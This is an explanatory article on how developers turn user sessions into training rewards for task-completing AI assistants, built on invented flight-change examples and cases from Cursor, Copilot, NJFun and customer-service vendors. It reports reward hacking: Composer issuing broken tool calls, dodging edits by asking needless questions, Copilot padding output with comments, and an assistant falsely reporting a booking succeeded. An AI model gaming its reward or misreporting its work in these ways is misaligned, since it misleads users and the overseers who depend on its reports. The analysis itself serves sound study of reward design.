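# Choosing reward objectives for training task-completing AI assistants from user outcomes

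## How a user's session becomes a training signal

A task-completing AI assistant is a language model that carries out people's requests using tools such as a booking system, a code editor or a search engine. Developers usually train the model first to predict text, then on examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which the model acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and is adjusted to score higher in future. The score can come from paid annotators or automatic tests. It can also come from the product's users, because every session leaves a record of how the task went.

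The model's behavior after training depends on which part of that record the developer uses as the score. Task completion, time taken and user satisfaction often favor the same behavior. When they conflict, training reinforces the behavior that scores best on the measure the developer chose.

### One request, four sessions

The four sessions below are invented. In each one, a user asks an assistant to move a flight to Tuesday morning and rates the session out of 5 at the end.

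| Session | What happens to the booking | What the assistant tells the user | Minutes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It moves to the right flight, after the assistant asks three questions | The change went through | 12 | 4 |
| B | It moves to the wrong day | The change went through | 3 | 5 |
| C | It stays as it was, because the assistant finds no suitable flight | There is no suitable flight | 5 | 2 |
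| D | It stays as it was, because the booking tool fails | The change went through | 2 | 5 |

The user in session B gives a 5 because of the confirmation and discovers two days later that the ticket is for the wrong day. The *user outcome* is what happened to the task and the user as a result of the session, whether or not anyone recorded it. A *signal* is the recorded trace of an outcome, such as a rating, a booking record or a follow-up message. In session B, the outcome is a ticket for the wrong day and the signal is a 5. Session C has the opposite mismatch, because the user learns the truth within five minutes and can make other plans, yet gives the lowest rating of the four sessions.

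### From request to reward

During a session, the software around the assistant logs the messages, the calls to the booking tool, what the tool returned, and the time of each. The log doesn't establish whether the session went well, so a developer has to decide which entries count as evidence of that. Some entries are *explicit feedback*, a judgement the user gives on purpose, like the ratings in the table. Others provide *implicit feedback*, a judgement the developer infers from the user's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta about its AI chatbot, lists possible signals of both kinds, including thumbs up or down, the sentiment of the user's next message, and whether the user comes back the next day.

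The developer then turns the chosen signals into a *reward*, a single number for an action or a whole session, which training tries to increase. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes this process for Composer, a coding model inside the Cursor code editor. The editor records how users respond to the model's work and sends those records to the training system. That system condenses billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) into rewards, then calculates new values for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Cursor tests the new version to check that it hasn't unexpectedly got worse at something. If it passes, the company releases it and uses the next users' sessions for another round of training. Each round takes about five hours.

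Decisions about which examples to discard can change what the model learns. Composer's developers at first threw out any example in which the model issued an invalid tool call. Broken calls therefore never earned a negative reward, and the model learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad examples. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend and would not want. Similarly, a developer who discards sessions with tool errors as faulty data would lose Session D, and with it the evidence that the assistant falsely claimed success.

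Explicit signals are also scarce. Users of Meta's chatbot could attach a heart to a reply, but only about 0.1% of replies received one. A common remedy is to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts a judgement or reaction, and use its prediction as the reward. Such a model can score any reply, including those no user reacted to. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million logged replies, after raising the share with a heart to 10%. It took the reply, the user's prompt and up to ten turns of conversation as input, and predicted the probability of a heart.

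Predicting the heart also adds a layer of guesswork, because the predicted heart stands in for the real one, which itself stands in for satisfaction. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of something nobody can measure directly. Han and colleagues describe the reactions as practical proxies and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the reward signal used to train language models from people's judgements as "at best a proxy objective".

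### From reward to a changed model

Training with rewards changes the model's *policy*, its rule for picking an action in each situation. For a language model, this rule is a set of probabilities, and training shifts them. Suppose that in session D, just after the booking tool returns an error, the model has a 30% chance of claiming success and a 70% chance of admitting the failure (these percentages are also invented). Training would change those percentages.

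A standard way to shift them is the *policy gradient*. In its simplest form the update is:

Δθ ∝ R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, which includes everything the model has to go on, such as the conversation so far and the error message. The action a is what the model did next, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The weights are θ, and Δθ is the change to them. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more probable. R is the reward, which determines how far to move the weights and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one. The update raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its reward, much as *Part 3* of OpenAI's Spinning Up course explains it. A negative reward lowers the log-probability.

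The logarithm corrects for how often the policy takes each action. A developer only sees the actions the policy took, and common actions appear in the recorded sessions more often than rare ones. The gradient of a logarithm equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so each appearance of a common action counts for less, which cancels the effect of its higher frequency. Averaged over enough sessions, the updates point in the direction that raises the expected reward.

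Suppose the developer of the flight assistant uses the ratings as the reward. All four are positive, so the bare formula pushes up the probability of everything the assistant did, including in session C. Over very many sessions this does no harm, because probabilities must add up to 1 and actions with higher rewards gain at the expense of the rest. With few sessions, the updates are erratic. Developers therefore subtract a *baseline*, most simply the average reward, which Lambert explains can reduce the noise without changing the expected update. The average rating in the table is 4, so after subtraction A has 0, B and D have +1 each, and C has −2. The update leaves the conduct in session A as likely as before, makes the wrong booking and the false claim more likely, and has its strongest effect in making the honest report that there was no flight less likely.

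A single reward for a whole session also doesn't show which step earned it. OpenAI points out that an action deserves credit only for rewards that arrive after it. This helps when rewards come at several points, but a rating comes once, after every step. Some algorithms add a second network that estimates how well the session is going at each step. Lambert notes that algorithms without one apply the same score to every token the model wrote. In session B, they would reinforce the greeting, the flight search and the wrong date equally, and only comparison across many sessions could separate them.

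The size of the reward assigned to each signal also matters. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives an example from Tab, Cursor's autocomplete, which proposes a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In the example, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the best policy is to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. Session C is roughly the flight assistant's version of showing nothing, but a reward based on ratings gives it the lowest score of any outcome.

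The formula holds only for *on-policy data*, meaning sessions from the same version of the model that is now being updated. (Lambert notes that people who train on preferences often use the term more loosely, for text from roughly the same edition of the model.) Once the weights change, the old sessions no longer reflect the current policy, and OpenAI warns that continuing to optimise on one batch usually makes performance collapse. Some algorithms take several steps on a batch by correcting for the difference between the old and new policies and limiting how much it can affect an update. Cursor instead collects new data quickly. Jain says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect data for the next step. This suits a signal that arrives in seconds much better than one that arrives late. The user in session B discovers the mistake after two days, and at Composer's pace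 the model could be nine versions further on by then.

### Spoken dialogue systems and NJFun

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, before large language models, researchers tried training spoken dialogue systems on the outcomes of users' tasks. These systems talked with callers over the telephone and looked things up for them. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert used a simulated user, while Walker, Fromer and Narayanan worked with people who checked their email by phone. Researchers in those years also fitted formulas that predicted user satisfaction from task success and from burdens on the caller, such as call length.

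*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; in draft by 2000) describes an experiment with NJFun, a telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey. The service used an error-prone speech recogniser to get an activity, a town and a time of day from each caller. The team used learning to decide whether the system should ask an open or a narrow question, and whether it should read back what it had recognised. These decisions came up in 42 distinct situations with two options each, giving 2^42 (more than four trillion) possible policies.

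For training, 54 AT&T employees from outside the project called NJFun to complete up to six tasks set by the experimenters, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. At each choice, NJFun picked at random between its two options so that the log would cover both. The reward was +1 if the system queried its database with exactly the activity, place and time in the task description, and −1 otherwise. The team used the resulting 311 calls to estimate how callers tended to respond to each choice, and then computed the policy with the highest expected reward. The policy gradient instead adjusts the policy directly, without modelling the callers. The learned policy opened with a broad question, used more directive ones when it had to ask again, and mostly asked for confirmation when the recogniser's confidence was low.

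Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to the new version. Completion rose from 52% to 64%, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059, against the usual threshold of 0.05), though the improvement was significant on a version of the measure that gave partial credit. The comparison also favors the new version because the earlier system chose at random. For a more realistic comparison, the team picked out the training calls that happened to follow each of five standard hand-designed policies. The learned policy did better than all five, but each of the five had only 5 to 15 calls, and the lead over the best of them could easily have been due to chance.

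The gain in completion, which the team had used as the reward, was uneven. On the last four tasks, when callers knew the system, completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two it fell from 66% to 55%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy favoured experienced users, since most of the training calls came from people who had already tried the system a couple of times. Callers also rated each call good, so-so or bad and answered questions about how easy it was and whether they would use NJFun regularly. None of those averages changed significantly.

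NJFun's experimenters wrote the callers' tasks, so unlike the developer of a deployed assistant, they knew what each caller was looking for and could check the database query against it. The developer of the flight assistant has only the user's words and the rest of the log, and has to choose an objective from those. Rewarding completion, checked against the booking record, would credit only session A. Rewarding speed would rank D first and A last. Rewarding satisfaction, as measured by the ratings, would tie B and D for first. The developer could also use *imitation* instead of rewards, training the model to reproduce the recorded actions of *operators*, the human workers who carry out requests like this one.

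## Task completion as a reward

A task is complete when the state the user asked for exists, for example when the flight is on Tuesday morning or the bug no longer occurs. A developer can reward completion by giving +1 for a finished task and −1 for an unfinished one, as NJFun's designers did, but it is difficult to find out whether the task is finished. Developers use several tests for this, which often give different results for the same session.

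### Five tests of completion

A test of task completion can produce *false positives*, which reward incomplete tasks, and *false negatives*, which leave completed tasks unrewarded. Both errors can grow during training because the update makes whatever earned undeserved reward more likely and good work that went unrewarded less likely.

The most direct test compares the end state with the request. For the flight, software checks the date and time in the booking record, regardless of what the assistant wrote or how the user felt. False negatives occur when the goal is described too narrowly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) makes this criticism of public coding benchmarks, which assume a small set of correct solutions and can penalise correct solutions that take another approach. Real requests specify less. Cursor's own benchmark draws on its engineers' actual sessions, and its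 median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. False positives occur when the description omits something that matters. For example, a check of the date and time would pass a Tuesday flight at three times the fare.

An easier test counts a task as complete if the assistant claims success in its final message, which is already in the log. But claiming success takes less work than completing the task, and a model can learn in training to make the claim without doing the work. The test also gives no credit to an assistant that finishes the task and then expresses doubt about it.

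The developer can instead rely on the user's confirmation, such as a click on a "yes" button or a message like "that worked". This is a good test when the user can see the result, as when a programmer runs the repaired program to check whether it still crashes. It is less reliable for the flight assistant, whose user mostly knows only what the assistant said. Many satisfied users also leave without confirming anything, so counting only confirmed tasks misses a lot of good work.

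Another option is to count a task as complete if the user doesn't get in touch again within a set time. This gives a result for every session and requires nothing from the user. However, users also stay silent because they gave up, went elsewhere or haven't yet noticed a mistake. Others come back about something new, and this method then counts a finished task as a failure.

When the assistant writes text or code, the developer can check whether the user keeps it. Keeping it takes some commitment, because the user has to live with the result. But people keep flawed work they haven't inspected, and they delete good work when their plans change.

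The table applies these tests to the four invented flight sessions. The results assume that the user in session B discovers the wrong date after two days and complains, that the user in C makes other plans without writing again, and that the user in D still hasn't noticed anything by the third day.

| Test | A: right flight | B: wrong day | C: no flight, honest report | D: tool failure, false report |
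|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking record matches the request | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Assistant reports success | Complete | Complete | Incomplete | Complete |
| User confirms at the end | Complete | Complete | Incomplete | Complete |
| No further contact for 24 hours | Complete | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| No further contact for 72 hours | Complete | Incomplete | Complete | Complete |
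| User keeps the change for 24 hours | Complete | Complete | Nothing to keep | Nothing to keep |

At the end of the session, the user's only evidence is the assistant's report, so the user's confirmation gives the same results here as the report and adds nothing the developer couldn't have read in the log. Only the booking record can distinguish session A from sessions B and D that same day.

Session C is a problem even when the reward is based on the booking record. The record correctly shows the task as incomplete, but no assistant could have done better, and a reward of −1 would discourage the assistant from honestly reporting that it found no suitable flight. The developer could accept a second end state, in which the assistant says that no suitable flight exists and a search of the airline's timetable confirms it. Without that search, the assistant could avoid the penalty on any hard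 request by saying "I couldn't find anything."

### When the developer doesn't know the goal

Checking the end state requires a record of what the user wanted. Singh and colleagues had one for every NJFun call because they had written the callers' tasks. *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2014) explains why a telephone service open to the public has no such record. Researchers measured completion for a restaurant-finding service by comparing the area, price and type of food the system had understood with what the caller had intended. In public use, nobody has recorded what the caller intended. The developer can count how many details the caller confirmed, but this gives only an estimate of completion.

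A record of the final action doesn't solve this either. In trials of an appointment-scheduling system, some callers booked a time when they were busy, according to the script the researchers had given them. The researchers could tell the task had failed because they knew the callers' calendars. With a real caller, the system would have recorded a valid appointment, with no sign of a problem.

El Asri and colleagues proposed learning from a set of dialogues where completion is known and carrying the lesson over to dialogues where it isn't. Each dialogue in the set has a score for how well it went. Two of them may end in what looks like the same state, with all three details filled in, even though the system misheard one caller. The method splits such an ending into a "completed" version and a "failed" version. It then estimates how good each action is twice, once with the endings split and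 once with them merged, and uses the difference to correct the reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, s′) + Q₁(s, a) − Q₀(s, a)

Here the system takes action a in situation s and arrives in situation s′. R is the reward learned from the scores with the endings merged. Q₀(s, a) is the total reward the system can expect from that point on, also with the endings merged, and Q₁(s, a) is the same estimate when completion is known. An action gains reward if knowing whether the task was completed makes it look better, and loses reward if it looks worse. The corrected reward depends only on s, a and s′, which the system can observe during a live call.

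The team tested this on 1,500 simulated dialogues with a restaurant service. They used a rank correlation to measure how closely each reward's ranking of the dialogues matched the ranking by true score (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse). The uncorrected reward levelled off at 0.85. The corrected one did better whenever the team trained it on more than 300 dialogues, and it reached 0.87 with 1,300. The gain is small, and the true scores came from a fixed formula applied to simulated callers, whereas real callers' reasons for a score are partly unknown. The team also hadn't yet tested whether a policy trained on the corrected reward would serve callers better.

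Rewarding actions that usually accompany success carries a further risk. If confirming each detail often preceded a completed task in the scored dialogues, the correction would reward confirming. A policy trained on it could then earn more reward by confirming more often, even in calls where this doesn't help.

### Suggestions that programmers accept

A code editor can avoid some of this guesswork, because the programmer either accepts a suggestion or ignores it. Cursor trains its Tab model on that choice, and in Jain's simplified example the model learns to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

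That threshold depends on the ratio between the reward for acceptance and the penalty for rejection. Suppose acceptance earns g and rejection costs c. A suggestion with a chance p of acceptance then has an expected reward of gp − c(1 − p). This is greater than zero, the reward for showing nothing, when

p > c / (g + c)

The example's values, g = 0.75 and c = 0.25, give a threshold of 25%, at which the programmer sees three unwanted suggestions for every useful one. If the developer changed the rewards to 0.85 and −0.15, the threshold would fall to 15%, and the model would interrupt more often. By choosing the rewards, the developer decides how much distraction to accept for each useful suggestion.

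GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, once hid suggestions that scored below 15% on a small separate model, according to a 2022 analysis that Jain describes. The model scored each suggestion from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Cursor instead chose to train Tab itself to hold back, so that it could use what the model had already learned about code.

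Cursor reported that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came from removing suggestions they would have rejected. Cursor wanted this because it considers wrong suggestions distracting, but the figures don't show that Tab completed more of programmers' work.

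An accept rate also doesn't measure how much each suggestion is worth. If programmers accept a suggested closing bracket 95% of the time and a suggested 400-character function 30% of the time, the bracket has the higher rate. Yet each bracket suggestion saves at most one keystroke, while each function suggestion saves 120 on average. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that it built the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Developers had told GitHub that the measure didn't reflect what they needed.

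GitHub responded by also optimising for *accepted-and-retained characters*, the amount of suggested text that stays in the programmer's code. It gives more weight to longer suggestions and none to text that the programmer accepts and later deletes. A later Copilot model raised accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The two measures together are more informative than either alone. For example, a model that offered only closing brackets could raise the acceptance rate but would add few retained characters.

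Counting characters has its own weakness, because padding adds characters too. During reinforcement learning, an early version of the model drifted towards longer completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and fixed it by penalising unnecessary commentary. The new metric may not have caused the problem, because GitHub describes the training reward as a combination of quality, relevance and helpfulness, and lists retained characters among the measures it uses to compare models on live users.

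### Edits that stay in the codebase

Cursor's Composer takes on whole requests, such as repairing a bug across several files, and a single keypress is weak evidence of whether such a request succeeded. Cursor does part of the training on simulated tasks, where it can inspect the finished code. For Composer 2, the reward in this stage depends on whether the code is correct, succinct and consistent with good engineering practice. Cursor also penalizes particular bad habits, such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. It added some extra rewards only after seeing a problem in training, such as the model leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments.

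Jackson and colleagues say they also train on real sessions mainly because the simulations reproduce the computer that runs Composer's commands much better than they reproduce the person giving instructions. The five-hour cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, but the signal is still noisy, and the team needs large batches of sessions to make progress.

The team A/B tested the results on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users. Edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before the user gets a response, fell by 10.3%. Persistence comes closest to measuring task completion, but the gain is modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, a margin of error, or how long an edit had to last. The largest change was in latency, which is a separate objective with its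 own penalty per minute.

If Cursor calculates persistence per edit, a model could also raise it by attempting only the edits most likely to survive. Composer learned to do something similar. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

The threshold formula for Tab shows why asking questions instead of editing earned Composer more reward. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0 (these numbers are invented). Asking then has a higher expected reward than editing whenever the chance of a good edit is below 50%. Tab also receives 0 for doing nothing, but a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. Composer's user is waiting for an edit they requested, so a needless question delays them, and the reward doesn't account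 for that delay.

Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, asking more questions never became a worse choice than doing the work. Without a fix, the share of sessions with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward function until the share was stable. Jackson and colleagues don't say what the change was.

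Composer's broken tool calls had a similar cause, since Cursor at first discarded those examples. In both cases the model learned to produce sessions that the reward didn't cover, because no score was better than a bad one. A developer who rewards the flight assistant for changes that users keep would face the same problem with sessions C and D, where users have no change to keep. Leaving both out of training would make refusing or falsely claiming success safer for the assistant than attempting a difficult booking.

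Jackson and colleagues nevertheless argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes the cheating. Real users are trying to get something done, and the researchers describe them as "less forgiving". If the reward captures what users want, then raising it must produce a better model, and each attempted hack points to a flaw in the training system.

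This argument holds only if users notice the cheating in time. Composer typically receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A programmer will quickly see code that doesn't run, but a subtle security flaw may stay in the codebase for months and still count as a success. The user in session B takes two days to notice the wrong date. The user's reaction also has to affect the reward. Users almost certainly noticed Composer's needless questions, yet the reward kept encouraging more, and Cursor discovered the problem by monitoring edit rates. The claim about a reward that truly captures what users want is true by definition, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show that any particular reward does so.

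### What counts as resolved in customer service

Customer-service assistants mostly give answers, which don't leave a file the developer can check. Vendors therefore rely heavily on customers' confirmation or silence. Many charge for each case the assistant resolves, so they define resolution unusually explicitly. TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* quotes the analyst Craig Durr, who puts the price per resolution at $0.99 for Intercom, $0.50 for HubSpot and $1.50 to $2.00 for Zendesk. He adds that these prices aren't comparable, since there is no standard for what "solved" means. Vendors treat a case as solved when there is no reply, no transfer to a human or no repeat contact within some period. The vendors that bill by these measures also choose them, and the measures don't distinguish a customer who gave up from a satisfied one.

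Intercom's rules for its assistant, Fin, confirm this. A *confirmed resolution* requires a message such as "that helped". An *assumed resolution* requires only that the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom says that a customer who leaves because they are frustrated with the answer still counts as an assumed resolution, and it charges for it. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. Neither safeguard covers a customer who quietly gives up and telephones the company instead.

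These are billing rules, and a developer who reused them as a reward would encourage guessing. When a customer never replies, Intercom records a resolution if Fin guessed at an answer, but not if it asked a clarifying question. Composer's reward, by contrast, encouraged asking too many questions.

The length of silence required varies between vendors. SparrowDesk, a smaller one, waits 24 hours. Zendesk has used 72 hours, combined with a check by an AI model that the assistant's response was relevant. Zendesk later described this check as a language model reading the conversation to verify that the assistant satisfied the request. This should catch some customers who left unhappy, such as one whose last message was a complaint. It could also reject session C, where the text shows that the user didn't get a new flight. In B and D, however, the text shows a request followed by a confirmation,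 so a model that reads only the text has no evidence that anything went wrong.

Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) separates two levels of success. A *contained resolution* is a meaningful request that the assistant handled without human involvement or follow-up. A *verified resolution* also needs signals that the result was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, but since May 2026 its headline resolution rate has included both. If 35 of 100 conversations end in verified resolutions and another 25 in contained ones, the reported rate would rise from 35% to 60% with no change in the service. A dissatisfied customer who says nothing can now raise the reported rate, because a contained resolution requires no sign of satisfaction.

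Few outsiders have measured how often systems mistake a customer's silence for a resolved problem. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, bosbeest (2025) reviewed 40 tickets that involved Fin over four weeks. Intercom had marked 16 of them as resolved, but bosbeest, a customer, judged that Fin hadn't solved 9 of those. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, another customer described a test on about 100 tickets, in which about 30% hadn't really been resolved automatically. In the comment's example, nobody wrote anything for 72 hours over a weekend because the customer was waiting for the company's staff to reply, and the system counted the ticket as resolved. Both checks are small and come from customers with a complaint, so they show that the error happens but not how common it is.

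The absence of a transfer to a human is also hard to interpret. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign of Airbnb's support assistant. In a live test, the share of replies classed as "hard escalation" to a human fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and "soft escalation" fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. But the number of customers handed to a human held roughly steady. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human appeared to rise by 5.1 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. A developer judging completion by the assistant's replies would have reported a much larger improvement than the number of hand-offs supports.

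*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of these measures. Their company, T-Tech, built an assistant to answer questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. For eight days it randomly assigned customers to the new assistant or to an older bot that followed set scenarios, with about 17,500 conversations on each side. The share of conversations closed without a human was 63.3% with the older bot and 80.8% with the new assistant. The team calls this share automation rather than resolution, because "closure does not necessarily mean resolution".

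Their repeat-contact figures support this caution. With the new assistant, 21.9% of customers' contacts led to another within 24 hours, 28.9% within 48 hours and 39.8% within five days. A developer that waits only one day would miss nearly half of the five-day returns. If the closure and repeat-contact figures cover the same conversations, at least 20.6% of all conversations both closed without a human and led to another contact within five days, because the closure rate of 80.8% and the repeat-contact rate of 39.8% add up to 120.6%. Some of those customers will have had a new question, so this isn't a failure rate, but the apparent success rate still depends heavily on how long the developer waits for repeat contacts.

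Customer satisfaction ratings did not show whether the new assistant was better than the old bot. Customers rated only 8.8% of conversations with the new assistant, and the average was slightly lower than for the old bot (4.38 against 4.45), a difference that was not statistically significant. T-Tech also paid for a more expensive test, in which trained assessors read samples of conversations without knowing which system had produced them. They found at least one error in 9.3% of the new assistant's interactions and in 25.9% of the old bot's. On this evidence, the new assistant was better than the old bot, which neither the ratings nor the closure rate could have established alone.

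T-Tech's training reward scored whether the assistant's factual claims were supported by the records it had looked up, and whether they covered what a human operator had correctly told the customer. The reward didn't include closure, so the model gained nothing in training from closing a conversation without solving the customer's problem. The company then used closure and operators' time to compare the resulting models on live customers. It also required that fewer than 5% of reviewed conversations contain a critical error, and the assessors found critical errors in 0.7%.

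## Completion time as a reward

A reward for completion alone gives the same score to an assistant that changes a flight in four minutes and one that takes twenty. A developer can favor the faster assistant by also rewarding a short *completion time*, the time from the request to the completed task. The developer then has to specify whose time counts, because a session can be quick for the assistant but slow for the user.

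### Four ways to measure time

*Elapsed time* is the time between the request and the result, including any time when nobody is working on the task. The user's *active time* is only the time the user spends on the task, whether reading, typing, checking or watching the screen for a reply. The *number of turns* counts the messages or exchanges in the conversation. *Latency* is the wait for each reply.

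An assistant can lower some measures of completion time by giving the user more to do. For example, a flight assistant that needs a booking reference could find it in the user's email, which takes 40 seconds, or ask the user for it, which takes one second. Asking cuts the latency, but the user then spends two minutes looking for the reference.

| Measure | How the assistant can lower it by shifting work to the user |
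|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Hand over unfinished work quickly, if the clock stops at the handover |
| User's active time | Leave checking and corrections until after the clock stops |
| Number of turns | Ask for ten details in one long message |
| Latency | Ask the user for things it could look up |

Active time is the hardest of the four to lower in this way, because the user's work during the session adds to it. It is also the hardest to measure, because a two-minute gap between messages could mean that the user was reading carefully or had stepped away.

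### A bonus minus a price per minute

The usual formula gives a bonus for a completed task and subtracts a charge for time:

R = B · z − c · t

Here z is 1 if the task passes the completion test and 0 if it doesn't, B is the bonus, t is the time taken and c is the penalty for each minute or turn. Peng, Li and colleagues (2018) used a reward of this kind in *Deep Dyna-Q* to train an assistant that books cinema tickets. A successful booking added 80 to the reward, a failure subtracted 40, and each turn subtracted 1 to encourage shorter conversations. Conversations could last at most 40 turns, so every success scored at least 40 in total and every failure scored −40 or less. The turn penalty therefore favoured quicker successes but could never make a failure score higher than a success.

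With a smaller bonus, a quick failure can score higher than a slow success. If success earns 20 and each minute subtracts 1, a success that takes 25 minutes scores −5, while a failure that takes two minutes scores −2. The table applies these values to the four invented flight sessions. The strict test checks the booking record, and the lax test accepts the assistant's own report of success.

| Session | Minutes | Reward, strict test | Reward, lax test |
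|---|---|---|---|
| A: right flight | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| B: wrong day | 3 | −3 | 17 |
| C: no flight, honest report | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| D: tool failure, false report | 2 | −2 | 18 |

Under the lax test, completion alone would give sessions A, B and D the same 20 points. The time penalty then ranks B and D, where the assistant did less work, above A. Under the strict test, A correctly ranks first, but C ranks last because the assistant spent longer looking for a flight than it spent on the false report in D. If the developer counts a verified report that no flight exists as a completed task, C's reward rises to 15.

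Another way to favour speed is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step before it arrives. Peng and colleagues set γ at 0.95, so a bonus of 80 is worth about 62 after five turns (80 × 0.95⁵) and about 29 after twenty. Unlike a fixed penalty per turn, this discount removes 5% of the remaining value each turn, so the same delay reduces a large reward by more than a small one.

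Discounting also shrinks later penalties, which can make stalling worthwhile. The ticket assistant receives a penalty of 40 if it fails now, but a total penalty of 1 + 0.95 × 40 = 39 if it takes one more turn and then fails. A policy that is likely to fail therefore scores slightly better by prolonging the conversation, despite the penalty for each turn. After training on 100 conversations with people, one version of the assistant completed no bookings and averaged 39 turns. In a sample conversation, it kept repeating the same questions. Peng and colleagues describe it as still behaving like a naive rule-based system, so discounting may not have caused the repetition, but it meant that failing sooner would not have improved the assistant's score.

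Singh and colleagues found that reasonable changes to the discount factor made little difference to the policy learned for NJFun, a telephone service, so they used no discounting.

### When the policy gives up or asks a question

A price on time gives the policy a rule for when to stop trying. Suppose the flight assistant could search for another m minutes, with a chance p of completing the task. The minutes it has already spent are gone whatever it does, so they don't affect the choice. With a bonus of 20 and a price of 1 per minute, continuing has an expected reward of 20p − m and stopping has a reward of 0. The policy should therefore continue only if

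20p > m

An eight-minute search with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 6 points before the time penalty. At 1 point per minute, the penalty is 8 points, so the policy stops. At 0.5 points per minute, the penalty is 4 points, so the policy continues. A user who has to be at a funeral on Tuesday would want the search at either rate.

A penalty for failure changes this rule, and the direction of the change depends on whether giving up counts as failing. Using the ticket assistant's values without discounting, suppose a booking would take ten more turns to finish. If giving up carries the same 40-point penalty as any other failure, continuing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 8% (10 ÷ 120). If giving up carries no penalty, the chance has to be above 42% (50 ÷ 120), because continuing risks a penalty that stopping avoids. Composer asked needless clarifying questions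 for a similar reason.

In the tests with people, Peng and colleagues also let users abandon a conversation that dragged on, and counted this as a failure. The penalty for long conversations therefore depended partly on the users' patience.

The same reasoning applies to whether an assistant asks a question. Suppose the flight assistant has an 80% chance of making the right change without asking, and a two-minute question would raise this to 88%. The question adds 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 to the expected bonus, but at a time penalty of 1 per minute it subtracts 2, so the policy won't ask. At 0.5 per minute the question subtracts only 1, so asking is better. The two options are equal at a penalty of 0.8 per minute.

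The same rule applies to checks. If re-reading the new booking takes half a minute and lets the assistant correct a mistake in 2% of cases, the check adds an average of 0.4 points. The policy skips it when the time penalty is 1 point per minute, because the check then incurs a penalty of 0.5 points, but performs it at 0.5 points per minute, when the penalty is only 0.25. The higher rate makes the assistant skip both the question and the check, even though the developer never tells it to be careless.

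The ratio of the completion bonus to the penalty per minute sets how much time a completed task is worth. With a bonus of 20 and a penalty of 1 per minute, a completed task is worth 20 minutes, and halving the penalty raises this to 40 minutes. The formula also treats all failures alike, although a ticket for the wrong day is worse than an unchanged ticket. If every failure in the question example is a wrong booking, an extra penalty of more than 5 for each wrong booking would make the question worth asking even at 1 per minute.

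### Call-centre staff judged by handling time

Call centres have long used this kind of incentive. Many track *average handle time*, the average time an agent spends on a call. An agent whose calls normally last three minutes can cut the average by almost 10% by hanging up on one caller in ten after five seconds.

Some agents at an Israeli bank hung up on customers to get extra rest, according to *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005), which analysed the bank's 1999 call records. From January to October, 7% of the calls that reached an agent lasted less than ten seconds, and the manager discovered that most of these were agents hanging up. After the bank took steps to stop this, the share fell to 2% in November and December. Brown and colleagues write that the practice is not uncommon and often results from incentive schemes that put too much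 weight on short calls or on the number of calls handled. They don't describe this bank's scheme, so it is unclear whether it encouraged agents to hang up.

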